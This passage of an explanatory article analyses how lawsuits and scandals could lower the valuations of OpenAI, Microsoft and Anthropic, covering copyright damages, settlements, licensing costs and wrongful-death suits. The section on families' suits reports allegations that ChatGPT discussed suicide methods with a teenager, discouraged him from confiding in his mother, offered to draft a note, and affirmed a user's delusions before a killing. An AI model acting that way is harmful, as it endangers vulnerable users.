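# Litigation and reputational risk in the valuation of OpenAI, Microsoft and other frontier AI companies

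## How can a lawsuit or a scandal change what an AI company is worth?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Investors value the largest labs at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, mainly for profits they expect years from now. Authors, news publishers, bereaved families and governments have brought claims against these companies, and many people distrust them. Both the claims and the distrust can lower a company's valuation, which is what the whole company is worth at the share price investors last paid. The amount a plaintiff demands is a poor guide to how much the valuation might fall.

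OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and charges businesses to use its models. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation and still controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. None of these shares trade on an exchange. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

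Microsoft is a much older business, and its shares are publicly traded. It sells office software, Windows, games and cloud computing. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion for the quarter that ended in June 2026.

Anthropic sells its Claude models, largely to businesses. In November 2026 it became the first major AI lab to list on a stock exchange, in a share sale covered by ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' projected stakes, which mostly carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, shows that an entity belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the general vote. A trust whose members have no financial interest in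 the company elects most of the board.

### Why the value lies so far ahead

A share is a claim on the cash a company will have left after paying its costs. Cash due later is worth less than cash today, so an analyst shrinks each future year's cash flow (CF) by a discount rate, *r*, and adds up the results:

Value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The discount rate, or cost of capital, is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. At 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now.

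Cash flows over the next few years make up a fair share of a mature company's value, but very little of the value of a lab that is still spending heavily to grow. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, worked backwards from a rumoured $2 trillion price for Anthropic. Assuming a 10% cost of capital and a generous after-tax operating margin of 30%, he found that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called disappointing. That is about $67 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow roughly eighteenfold to justify the $2 trillion price.

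If the market takes fifteen years to mature instead of ten, Damodaran's required revenue rises to nearly $2 trillion, mostly because five more years of compounding at 10% multiply the cash needed by 1.6. Lawsuits and scandals often cause delays, which are expensive even when nothing else goes wrong.

### The routes from harm to value

Most obviously, a lawsuit or scandal can lower a company's value through a one-time judgment, fine or settlement. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, so a bill of a few billion dollars would not have threatened its survival.

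A lawsuit or scandal can also raise a company's costs permanently. A court might require a lab to pay for licences to train on copyrighted work, or a regulator might require age checks, outside audits and more staff to review dangerous conversations. Suppose a company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue and must permanently pay one of those cents to copyright owners. Its profit falls by a thirtieth, and its value falls by roughly the same proportion. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% royalty would therefore reduce its value by about $33 billion. Damodaran expects AI companies to face scandals over the misuse of personal data, followed by tighter rules and higher costs, as social media companies did.

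A lawsuit or scandal can also lead customers to buy less or buy later. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or ask for extra contractual protection, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Lost sales reduce a lab's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue, because much of its spending is fixed in advance. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11%. At that margin, an 11% fall in revenue with no matching fall in costs would wipe out the operating profit.

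An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can cause the same damage immediately. If a judge or an agency bars a lab from selling its best model, the lab loses the revenue from that model but still has to pay its computing bills. A lab may also choose to hold a model back. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

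Bad news can also force a company to give up a larger share of itself to raise the same amount of money. If investors value a company at $1 trillion before it raises $100 billion, the new investors get 9.1% of the enlarged business. If bad news has cut that value to $800 billion, they get 11.1%. Timing matters too, because a trial can coincide with a stock market listing. Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, thought trials in the main copyright litigation against OpenAI could stretch into 2027, the year Friar has since named for the listing.

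Finally, a lawsuit or scandal can affect a company's value through its people. Executives who are preparing testimony have less time to run the company, though nobody has a good way to price that time. Investors seem to put a high value on a few individuals. Damodaran notes that Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, more than $100 billion, when Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, left in 2026. This is only one case, and other news may also have moved the share price.

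How much all this matters is debatable. Rolfes does not see regulation as much of a hurdle for Anthropic, since rules only set a standard the company has to meet, and considers computing power and energy larger problems. But Rolfes takes the failure of an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf) seriously as an investment risk, and expects the harm to come through liability, regulation, security costs, slower deployment and lost trust.

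### How legal and reputational harm feed each other

Legal risk is the chance that a court, a regulator or a settlement will require a company to pay or to change what it does. Reputational risk is the chance that people will choose not to deal with the company after a bad enough story. A bank may stop using its chatbot, an engineer may turn down a job there, or a town may refuse its data centre.

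Legal and reputational risks are hard to separate in practice. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which may embarrass it whether or not it wins. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ended. Bad publicity can also lead to more lawsuits, because news of an injury brings forward other people with similar injuries, and elected officials have more reason to sue an unpopular company.

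Attempts to repair a company's reputation can worsen its legal problems. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with content owners, including Disney, which bring it goodwill and material. Bason pointed out that such deals may also suggest that the company accepts that copyright owners deserve payment, which is awkward when it is arguing in court that it needs no permission.

Damodaran observes that business customers give AI products access to their secrets, so AI companies compete to look trustworthy. A lab that charges more because customers trust it has more to lose from a given incident than one that competes on price. Anthropic is a clear example because its brand is based on safety.

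### Putting numbers on it

The routes collapse into three terms:

Fall in value = expected one-off loss + present value of lost cash flow + effect of a higher discount rate

Expected loss is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A guaranteed payment of $5 billion and a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 billion have the same expected loss.

A hypothetical lab reinvests everything for ten years, so it has no spare cash. In year eleven it has $155.6 billion left over, and this annual surplus grows by 4% a year forever. With a discount rate of 10%, the lab's value at the end of year ten is 155.6 / (0.10 − 0.04), or about $2.59 trillion. Dividing that by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.594, to discount it over ten years gives a value today of about $1 trillion. Each row below changes only one assumption.

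| Shock | Value afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A $5 billion payment now | $995 billion | 0.5% |
| Licences and safeguards absorb 2% of every year's cash flow | $980 billion | 2.0% |
| Long-run growth of 3.5% instead of 4% | $923 billion | 7.7% |
| All cash flow arrives one year late | $909 billion | 9.1% |
| A discount rate of 10.5% instead of 10% | $882 billion | 11.8% |

Microsoft earned $5 billion about every 13 days in the quarter to June 2026. A cost of that size would reduce the hypothetical lab's value as much as a 19-day delay or a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the discount rate.

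Now suppose one scandal brings the payment to plaintiffs, the 2% lasting cost and the half-point rise in the discount rate together. These reduce the company's value by $5 billion, $20 billion and about $115 billion respectively. The last figure is a little smaller than in the table because the higher discount rate applies to cash flow that the lasting cost has already reduced. In total the company loses about 14% of its value, and the payment accounts for less than 4% of that loss.

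These large figures depend on the harm being permanent, and often it will not be. A lab that loses customers for six months may win them back with a better model. If a cost falls on every lab, the labs may pass it on to customers through higher prices. It may even help the richest labs, which can afford licences that a start-up cannot.

The discount rate needs the most care. Standard finance theory holds that an investor who owns shares in many companies can diversify away the risk of a lawsuit against one of them. The lawsuit should therefore lower the cash flows the investor expects but not change the discount rate, and an analyst who adjusts both counts the same harm twice. A higher rate is easier to justify when the harm would affect many holdings at once. By Damodaran's figures, the seven technology giants that dominate the US market had a combined value of $23.7 trillion in August 2026.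 Most of them have invested heavily in AI, so an investor could not easily diversify away the risk of a ruling that made training models much more expensive.

### What plaintiffs claim, what a company should expect and what it pays

Headline claims are high partly because US copyright law lets owners seek statutory damages without proving a loss. The law sets a range for these damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, so if a lab copied a million works, its opponents can cite a figure of $150 billion.

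Few cases end near the top of such a range. In the invented example, the lab might have a 75% chance of winning on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without consent. If it lost, the court might award $10,000 a work, or $10 billion in total. The expected loss would then be $2.5 billion, a sixtieth of the $150 billion headline figure. The two sides might still settle at $3 billion. The lab would pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk of a $10 billion judgment, or a far worse one, and to save legal fees and time. The plaintiffs would accept much less than they demanded because they could wait for years and get nothing. The same case can therefore be accurately described by the top of the range ($150 billion), the expected loss ($2.5 billion) or the settlement ($3 billion). Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is a figure of the last kind.

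A settlement can therefore raise a company's value even though it uses up cash, because it replaces an unknown liability with a known cost. Bason thinks copyright suits trouble investors more because nobody can say how much is at stake than because the plaintiffs are sure to win. Investors can accept some uncertainty. City AM notes that Uber and Lyft both went public before courts had decided whether their drivers were employees. But copyright damages grow with the number of works copied, and AI labs have copied a great many.

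Adding up expected losses also hides the main danger, that many of these claims could succeed together. A lab facing 100 suits, each with a 5% chance of costing it $1 billion, has an expected loss of $5 billion whether or not the suits are related. If they are independent, as disputes over a patent, an office lease and a dismissal would be, wins and losses largely cancel out, and the chance that the total exceeds $10 billion is about 1%. If all 100 depend on the same question, the lab has a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of paying $100 billion.

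The outcomes of claims against AI companies tend to be linked. Many copyright suits depend on whether training is fair use, and many injury suits concern the same few products and design choices. One appeal ruling or damning internal document can change the likely outcome of dozens of cases at once. The claims are neither fully independent nor fully linked, and nobody can measure how closely linked they are.

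Anthropic could have paid a $10 billion bill from its reserves, but a $100 billion bill would have consumed three quarters of the cash it held when it filed. It would then have had to raise more from investors who had just learned that its rivals faced the same ruling. Insurance might not cover the shortfall. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

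## How much could the copyright cases cost?

Copyright cases are the clearest example of claims that could succeed together. The possible losses are fairly easy to calculate because US law sets damages per work.

A copyright owner who proves infringement can seek either actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 per work if the infringer acted wilfully, meaning knowingly or with reckless disregard for the owner's rights. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. A jury can choose almost any figure within these limits.

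The law grants one award per work infringed, no matter how many copies are made, so a company that illegally copies a million novels once each owes a million awards. Labs train models on as much text as they can gather, which means copying a great many works. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes a court filing in which Anthropic said it had trained Claude on song lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works. At $750 per work, the awards for a billion works would total $750 billion.

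Two rules can reduce the number of works that count toward statutory damages. Owners can generally claim these damages only for works they registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement, or within three months of publication, and most writing on the internet is unregistered. The parts of a compilation, such as the songs on an album, may also count as one work. Lawyers on both sides therefore spend much of their effort arguing over that number.

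### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its use of pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled partly for each side.

A court deciding on fair use weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Alsup found that training was fair use because a lab copies the books to build something very different from them. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, and Alsup ruled that this violated the authors' rights, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). On Alsup's reasoning,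 Anthropic would have owed these authors nothing for training if it had bought every copy.

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. This affected the potential cost more than any other step in the case. Without it, the authors, who had ten books between them, could have won at most $1.5 million.

The final class list held 482,460 works, far fewer than 7 million books. To qualify, a book needed a standard book identifier and a copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to be made before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that most titles failed these tests.

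| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

Claims Journal put the potential damages at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that would have required at least 1.3 million eligible books, more than were on the final list. Even $72.4 billion, though, was more than Anthropic's valuation in its March 2025 funding round, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts at $61.5 billion.

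A trial on damages was due in December 2025. If the authors had an 80% chance of winning, Anthropic's expected loss would have equalled the settlement at an average award of about $3,900 a work. A jury could easily have awarded more. In 2019 a jury in Virginia awarded Sony Music and other record companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox Communications for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the damages in 2024.

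The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to undo the class certification. Courts also might not have upheld a verdict of many billions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes a judge's warning in an earlier case that huge statutory awards to a large class can violate the defendant's right to due process. The same order notes that the most common award in copyright cases is $750, a quarter of what the authors got.

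The two sides agreed terms in August 2025. Alsup at first refused to approve them and accused the lawyers of preparing to force a deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September. By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, and Anthropic gets no refund for the rest. After Alsup retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

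Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments. Notebookcheck lists them as $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, $450 million within a year of preliminary approval and $450 million within two years. Anthropic made the first $450 million payment on 19 August 2026, according to AllMind. The last is due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if one comes sooner. Whether the November listing counts depends on how the settlement agreement defines that phrase. According to the Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site, owners can expect about 70% of their money in late November 2026 and the rest after Anthropic's final payment.

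Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for a narrow release. Owners of the listed books gave up their claims over its downloading and copying of those books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic does later, and owners of unlisted books gave up nothing. Another 350 class members opted out, and Anthropic could owe them at most $270 million for their 1,802 works. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) mentions separate suits under way, including one involving the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul.

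### The music publishers

Universal, Concord and ABKCO, which own or manage song rights, first sued Anthropic in October 2023, and their case now concerns the lyrics to 499 songs. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes their request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in serious dispute. The publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to find that Anthropic infringed both when it trained Claude on the lyrics and when Claude reproduced them. Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear by typing the requests.

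It is hard to tell how Lee will rule. On 21 October 2026 she seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Anthropic could owe at most about $75 million in this case. The reasoning matters more than the money, because Alsup never had to decide whether Claude's answers infringe anyone's rights.

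The same publishers brought a much larger suit in January 2026. They sought over $3 billion for more than 20,000 songs and said Anthropic had taken the compositions from "notorious pirate sites", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The piracy claim follows the theory that worked in Bartz. AllMind found 21,231 works in a later version of the complaint, so the $3 billion figure is based on the maximum award for wilful infringement for every song. The total would be $64 million at the Bartz rate of roughly $3,000 per work, or about $2.1 billion at the rate the Cox jury chose.

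On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed the claims in this larger suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint. Two other large publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, had sued Anthropic and two of its founders on 28 August, again for up to $150,000 a work. A person who directs an infringement can be liable alongside the company, so suing founders puts pressure on the people who decide whether to settle. That case is still at an early stage.

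### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now overseeing that suit along with those of other news publishers and a group of authors. The publishers say the two companies copied millions of articles to train their models, and that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sometimes reproduce those articles nearly word for word. The authors also say OpenAI downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, one of the sites Anthropic used.

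The piracy claim is the closest to Bartz and has led to a long fight over evidence. OpenAI deleted two collections of books from Library Genesis in 2022, before the authors sued. In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, ordered the company to hand over messages with its lawyers about the deletion. OpenAI contested the order. Messages showing that staff knew the copying was illegal would help the authors prove wilfulness, which raises the maximum award fivefold.

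Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The news publishers want to measure how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for ordinary users. OpenAI has argued that the Times produced its examples of copying with contrived prompts. If copying is rare in those conversations, the publishers will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT replaces a subscription.

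Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025, and in October 2025 he also let the authors argue that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels infringe. More recent orders have at least partly favored OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's own account, which is that the court granted a motion to strike and issued two orders narrowing claims in 2026.

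OpenAI and Microsoft have both asked Judge Stein to rule that training is fair use. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft makes this argument for the model behind Copilot. The US government filed a brief supporting them, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organizations filed their opposition on 23 October 2026, and Stein had not ruled on the question by early November.

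OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 of the supporting briefs, including one from Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. Rijo points out that the selection leaves out every brief for the publishers. It also leaves out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and took neither side. Wikimedia agreed that training was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

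The news publishers assert 10.8 million works, over twenty times as many as in Bartz.

| Pending case | Works | At $750 | At $3,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First music publishers' suit against Anthropic | 499 | $0.4 million | $1.5 million | $75 million |
| Second music publishers' suit (dismissed, may return) | 21,231 | $16 million | $64 million | $3.2 billion |
| News publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $32.4 billion | $1.62 trillion |

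The last figure is nearly twice the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. A court is unlikely to award that much, partly because of the due process problem and partly because it may count far fewer works. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers New York held that an album sold as a unit was one work, however many songs were on it. OpenAI could argue that each issue of a newspaper is also one work. If each issue contained 150 of the asserted articles, 10.8 million articles would become 72,000 works. The minimum award would then fall to $54 million and the maximum for wilful infringement to $10.8 billion. The publishers can respond that they also published each article separately online, so each should count as its own work.

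If OpenAI and Microsoft infringed a work together, its owner could win only one award for it, but could collect the full amount from either company.

### How other rulings change the odds

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court ruled in Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Meta won, but only because the authors had made weak arguments and offered too little evidence. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

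The two judges differed mainly over market harm. Chhabria worried about dilution, in which a model trained on romance novels, for example, produces so many new ones that human authors sell fewer books, even though none of the new books copies an existing one. Alsup had rejected that idea, reasoning that nobody could object to schoolchildren learning to write well and then competing with established authors. Dilution is now also an issue before Stein, and Rijo reports that OpenAI's side has attacked the theory in several briefs. If Stein accepts it and the publishers can support it with sales figures, they could win without showing that ChatGPT reproduces any article.

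Thomson Reuters v. Ross has gone further through the courts than any of these cases. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, copied summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the copying was not fair use, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

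The ruling is less dangerous to the large labs than it sounds. Ross's tool competed directly with the service whose text it had copied. It also pointed users to existing court decisions instead of writing anything new, which is why the Third Circuit distinguished it from generative AI. The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind courts in California or New York. News publishers may still find the ruling useful, because people who ask a chatbot about the news may not visit a newspaper's website.

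The Ross case also shows how long these cases take. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020 and waited more than six years for an appeal ruling. Ross had shut down by early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI can afford its lawyers, but a similar wait would delay a final ruling in the Times case until the end of the decade.

The most important European ruling so far concerns song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court, a court of first instance, found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics. It held that memorized text inside a model is legally a copy, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced, rejecting the argument, which Anthropic is now making in California,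 that users are to blame. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in a case about images, holding that an image model that stores no pictures is not an infringing copy.

Damages for nine songs cost OpenAI very little. But if a model can itself be an illegal copy, a court has grounds to restrict the model as well as award damages.

### Could a court order a lab to destroy a model?

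US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. In its original complaint, the Times sought the destruction of every GPT model and training set that contained its work. US regulators have made smaller companies, including the photo app company Everalbum in 2021, delete algorithms built on improperly collected data. No US court has ordered a frontier lab to delete a model in a copyright case.

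A judge would have good reasons to refuse to order a model destroyed. A copyright owner who wants an injunction must normally show that money would not be enough and that the order would not harm the public or burden the defendant unreasonably. One newspaper's articles make up a tiny part of a training set, and destroying the model would hurt millions of users uninvolved in the dispute. The judge could instead order the lab to filter the model's answers or pay a royalty.

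The Bartz settlement shows how the parties can settle without the deletion of AI models. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and stated that none of them had been in the training data of any model it had sold. A lab that had sold models trained on pirated files could not have given this assurance. One objector also asked for AI models to be deleted, but the court said this went beyond the settlement.

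The loss would also depend on how the judge worded an order. Labs replace their main models every few months, so an order in 2027 that named only the models in the original complaint would destroy products few people still used. An order covering any later model trained on the same data could stop sales until the lab had removed the material and trained again. For the $1 trillion lab in the last section, a one-year delay to all cash flow lowered its value by 9.1%, or $91 billion. A 2% chance of such a delay would have an expected cost of $1.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic paid in Bartz. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate the probability well without a past case.

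### Licences as a permanent cost

A lab that loses on fair use will probably end up paying for licences, as some already do. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, and in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 a book for three years' use.

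At that rate, the 482,460 books in Bartz would cost about $800 million a year. Paying that every year forever would have a present value of about $8 billion at a 10% discount rate, more than five times the settlement. The yearly cost would be 1.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. This covers only one class of works and one lab, and news, music, pictures and film would add to the cost.

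How the lab pays matters as much as the initial price. A flat fee shrinks as a share of revenue when the company grows, and investors in frontier labs are counting on enormous growth. If revenue at the lab in this example grew tenfold, an $800 million fee would fall to about 0.1% of revenue, while a 1.2% royalty would rise to $8 billion a year. Copyright owners who believe the labs' growth forecasts should therefore hold out for a percentage.

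AI labs would still pay licence fees even if they won completely on fair use. They may want current news, articles behind a paywall, or the right to show long extracts in their answers. In Wikimedia's view, showing web pages in answers would need permission even if training did not. Winning would mostly strengthen the labs' bargaining position, because they could refuse to pay for old text they already have.

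OpenAI's licensing deals may look like an admission, as Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested, but courts have disagreed on whether such deals matter legally. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm, because an owner is not entitled to charge for a fair use. The trial judge in Ross, Stephanos Bibas, did count the damage to a possible market for training data. If Stein follows Bibas, every licence OpenAI signs could help the publishers show that such a market exists.

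### Can an investor put a limit on the loss?

Bason considered Anthropic much better placed than OpenAI to go public. He told City AM that Anthropic's remaining disputes after Bartz were mostly with music publishers and Reddit, and that settling them would leave it with "a defined cost structure, rather than existential risk". OpenAI faced many more plaintiffs and had no ruling that it could train on copyrighted work without permission.

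The pending music claims against Anthropic would total a few billion dollars at the statutory maximum, while nobody can estimate what OpenAI and Microsoft might owe the news publishers to within a factor of a hundred. Anthropic listed its shares even though the music cases are unresolved and Sony and Warner Chappell have joined the litigation.

Anthropic's legal advantage is also weaker than it looks. The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors* quotes Anthropic's lawyers as saying that the Bartz ruling on training "remains intact". The ruling stands partly because the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. It does not bind other trial judges, and Judge Chhabria disagreed with part of it within two days. Anthropic's S-1 acknowledges that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright applies to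 training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

The labs have a serious defence. Both US judges who have ruled so far on training large language models sided with the lab on that question, and the federal government supports the same result in New York. Bartz suggests that a lab can limit its losses over pirated books to a sum it can afford. The unbounded risk is a final ruling that training itself infringes, which Bason called the worst case. Anthropic would be exposed along with OpenAI and Microsoft, because its settlement covers only past copying of 482,460 books and Claude was trained on billions of other works.

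## What do the suits over deaths, violence and children's safety put at stake?

OpenAI also faces suits over what ChatGPT has told people. Families blame it for suicides, killings and delusions, and ten states accuse the company of misleading the public about its safety. An eleventh state, California, has sued over how OpenAI tests its models. No statute sets a range of damages for a death, as copyright law does for each work. The cost depends on juries, how many people sue and how courts count violations of consumer law.

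### The families' suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines say ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

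Many later suits make the same claims as the Raines, starting with defective design. California holds the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful, a rule known as strict liability. A family can argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits. On the second argument, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to justify the design. This is awkward for OpenAI because the Raines' complaint alleges that it told its model to refuse requests for copyrighted text outright, but only to "take extra care" with suicidal users.

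The Raines also accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could foster dependence and endanger vulnerable people. Finally, they accuse the company of negligence, saying it squeezed months of planned safety tests on its GPT-4o model into a week to get ahead of a Google launch.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three by people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts a dozen suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed with other lawyers in California courts before October 2026. The group filed four more on 14 October. The day before, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

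Many of the California suits are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and Tech Justice Law expects its four new suits to join. In such a proceeding, one judge handles the early stages of similar cases from different courts. Each family keeps its own claim and can have its own trial, unlike in a class action. But the families share evidence and face the same early rulings, so their chances of winning improve or worsen together.

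In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued Microsoft, along with OpenAI and Altman, over her death. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, had killed the 83-year-old and then himself that August. The estate says ChatGPT had agreed with his beliefs that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. Shareholders are not normally liable for what a company does, so the estate accuses Microsoft of taking part by approving the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. If a court accepts that argument, other families who blame GPT-4o could use it against Microsoft too.

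### OpenAI's defences

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said Adam had broken its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

The terms also cap what OpenAI owes a user at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. That cap is unlikely to protect the company much in these suits. California lets minors cancel most contracts and does not let companies use contracts to escape liability for gross negligence. The terms also don't protect OpenAI in a case like that of Adams, who was not the ChatGPT user.

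In May 2025 a Georgia judge threw out a radio host's libel suit over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But a parent would not learn from that warning that a child might become dependent on the chatbot.

OpenAI also says it has worked with mental health clinicians to train ChatGPT to recognize distress better and guide people towards help, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model many of the families blame, from ChatGPT. California generally gives families two years after a death to sue, so most new death claims over GPT-4o would have to be filed by early 2028.

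### What the families' claims could cost

A social media case gives a rough idea of what these suits could cost OpenAI. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for addiction and depression. An award of that size in each of the sixteen Tech Justice Law suits would total $96 million, about 0.01% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Juries may award more for a death, but even awards ten times as large would total only about 0.1% of the valuation.

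The number of claims matters more. At $6 million each, 10,000 successful claims would cost $60 billion, or 7% of the valuation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Very few of them would have a case, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But with so many people, even a tiny failure rate could produce thousands of claims.

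### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and US courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its maker designed it to do.

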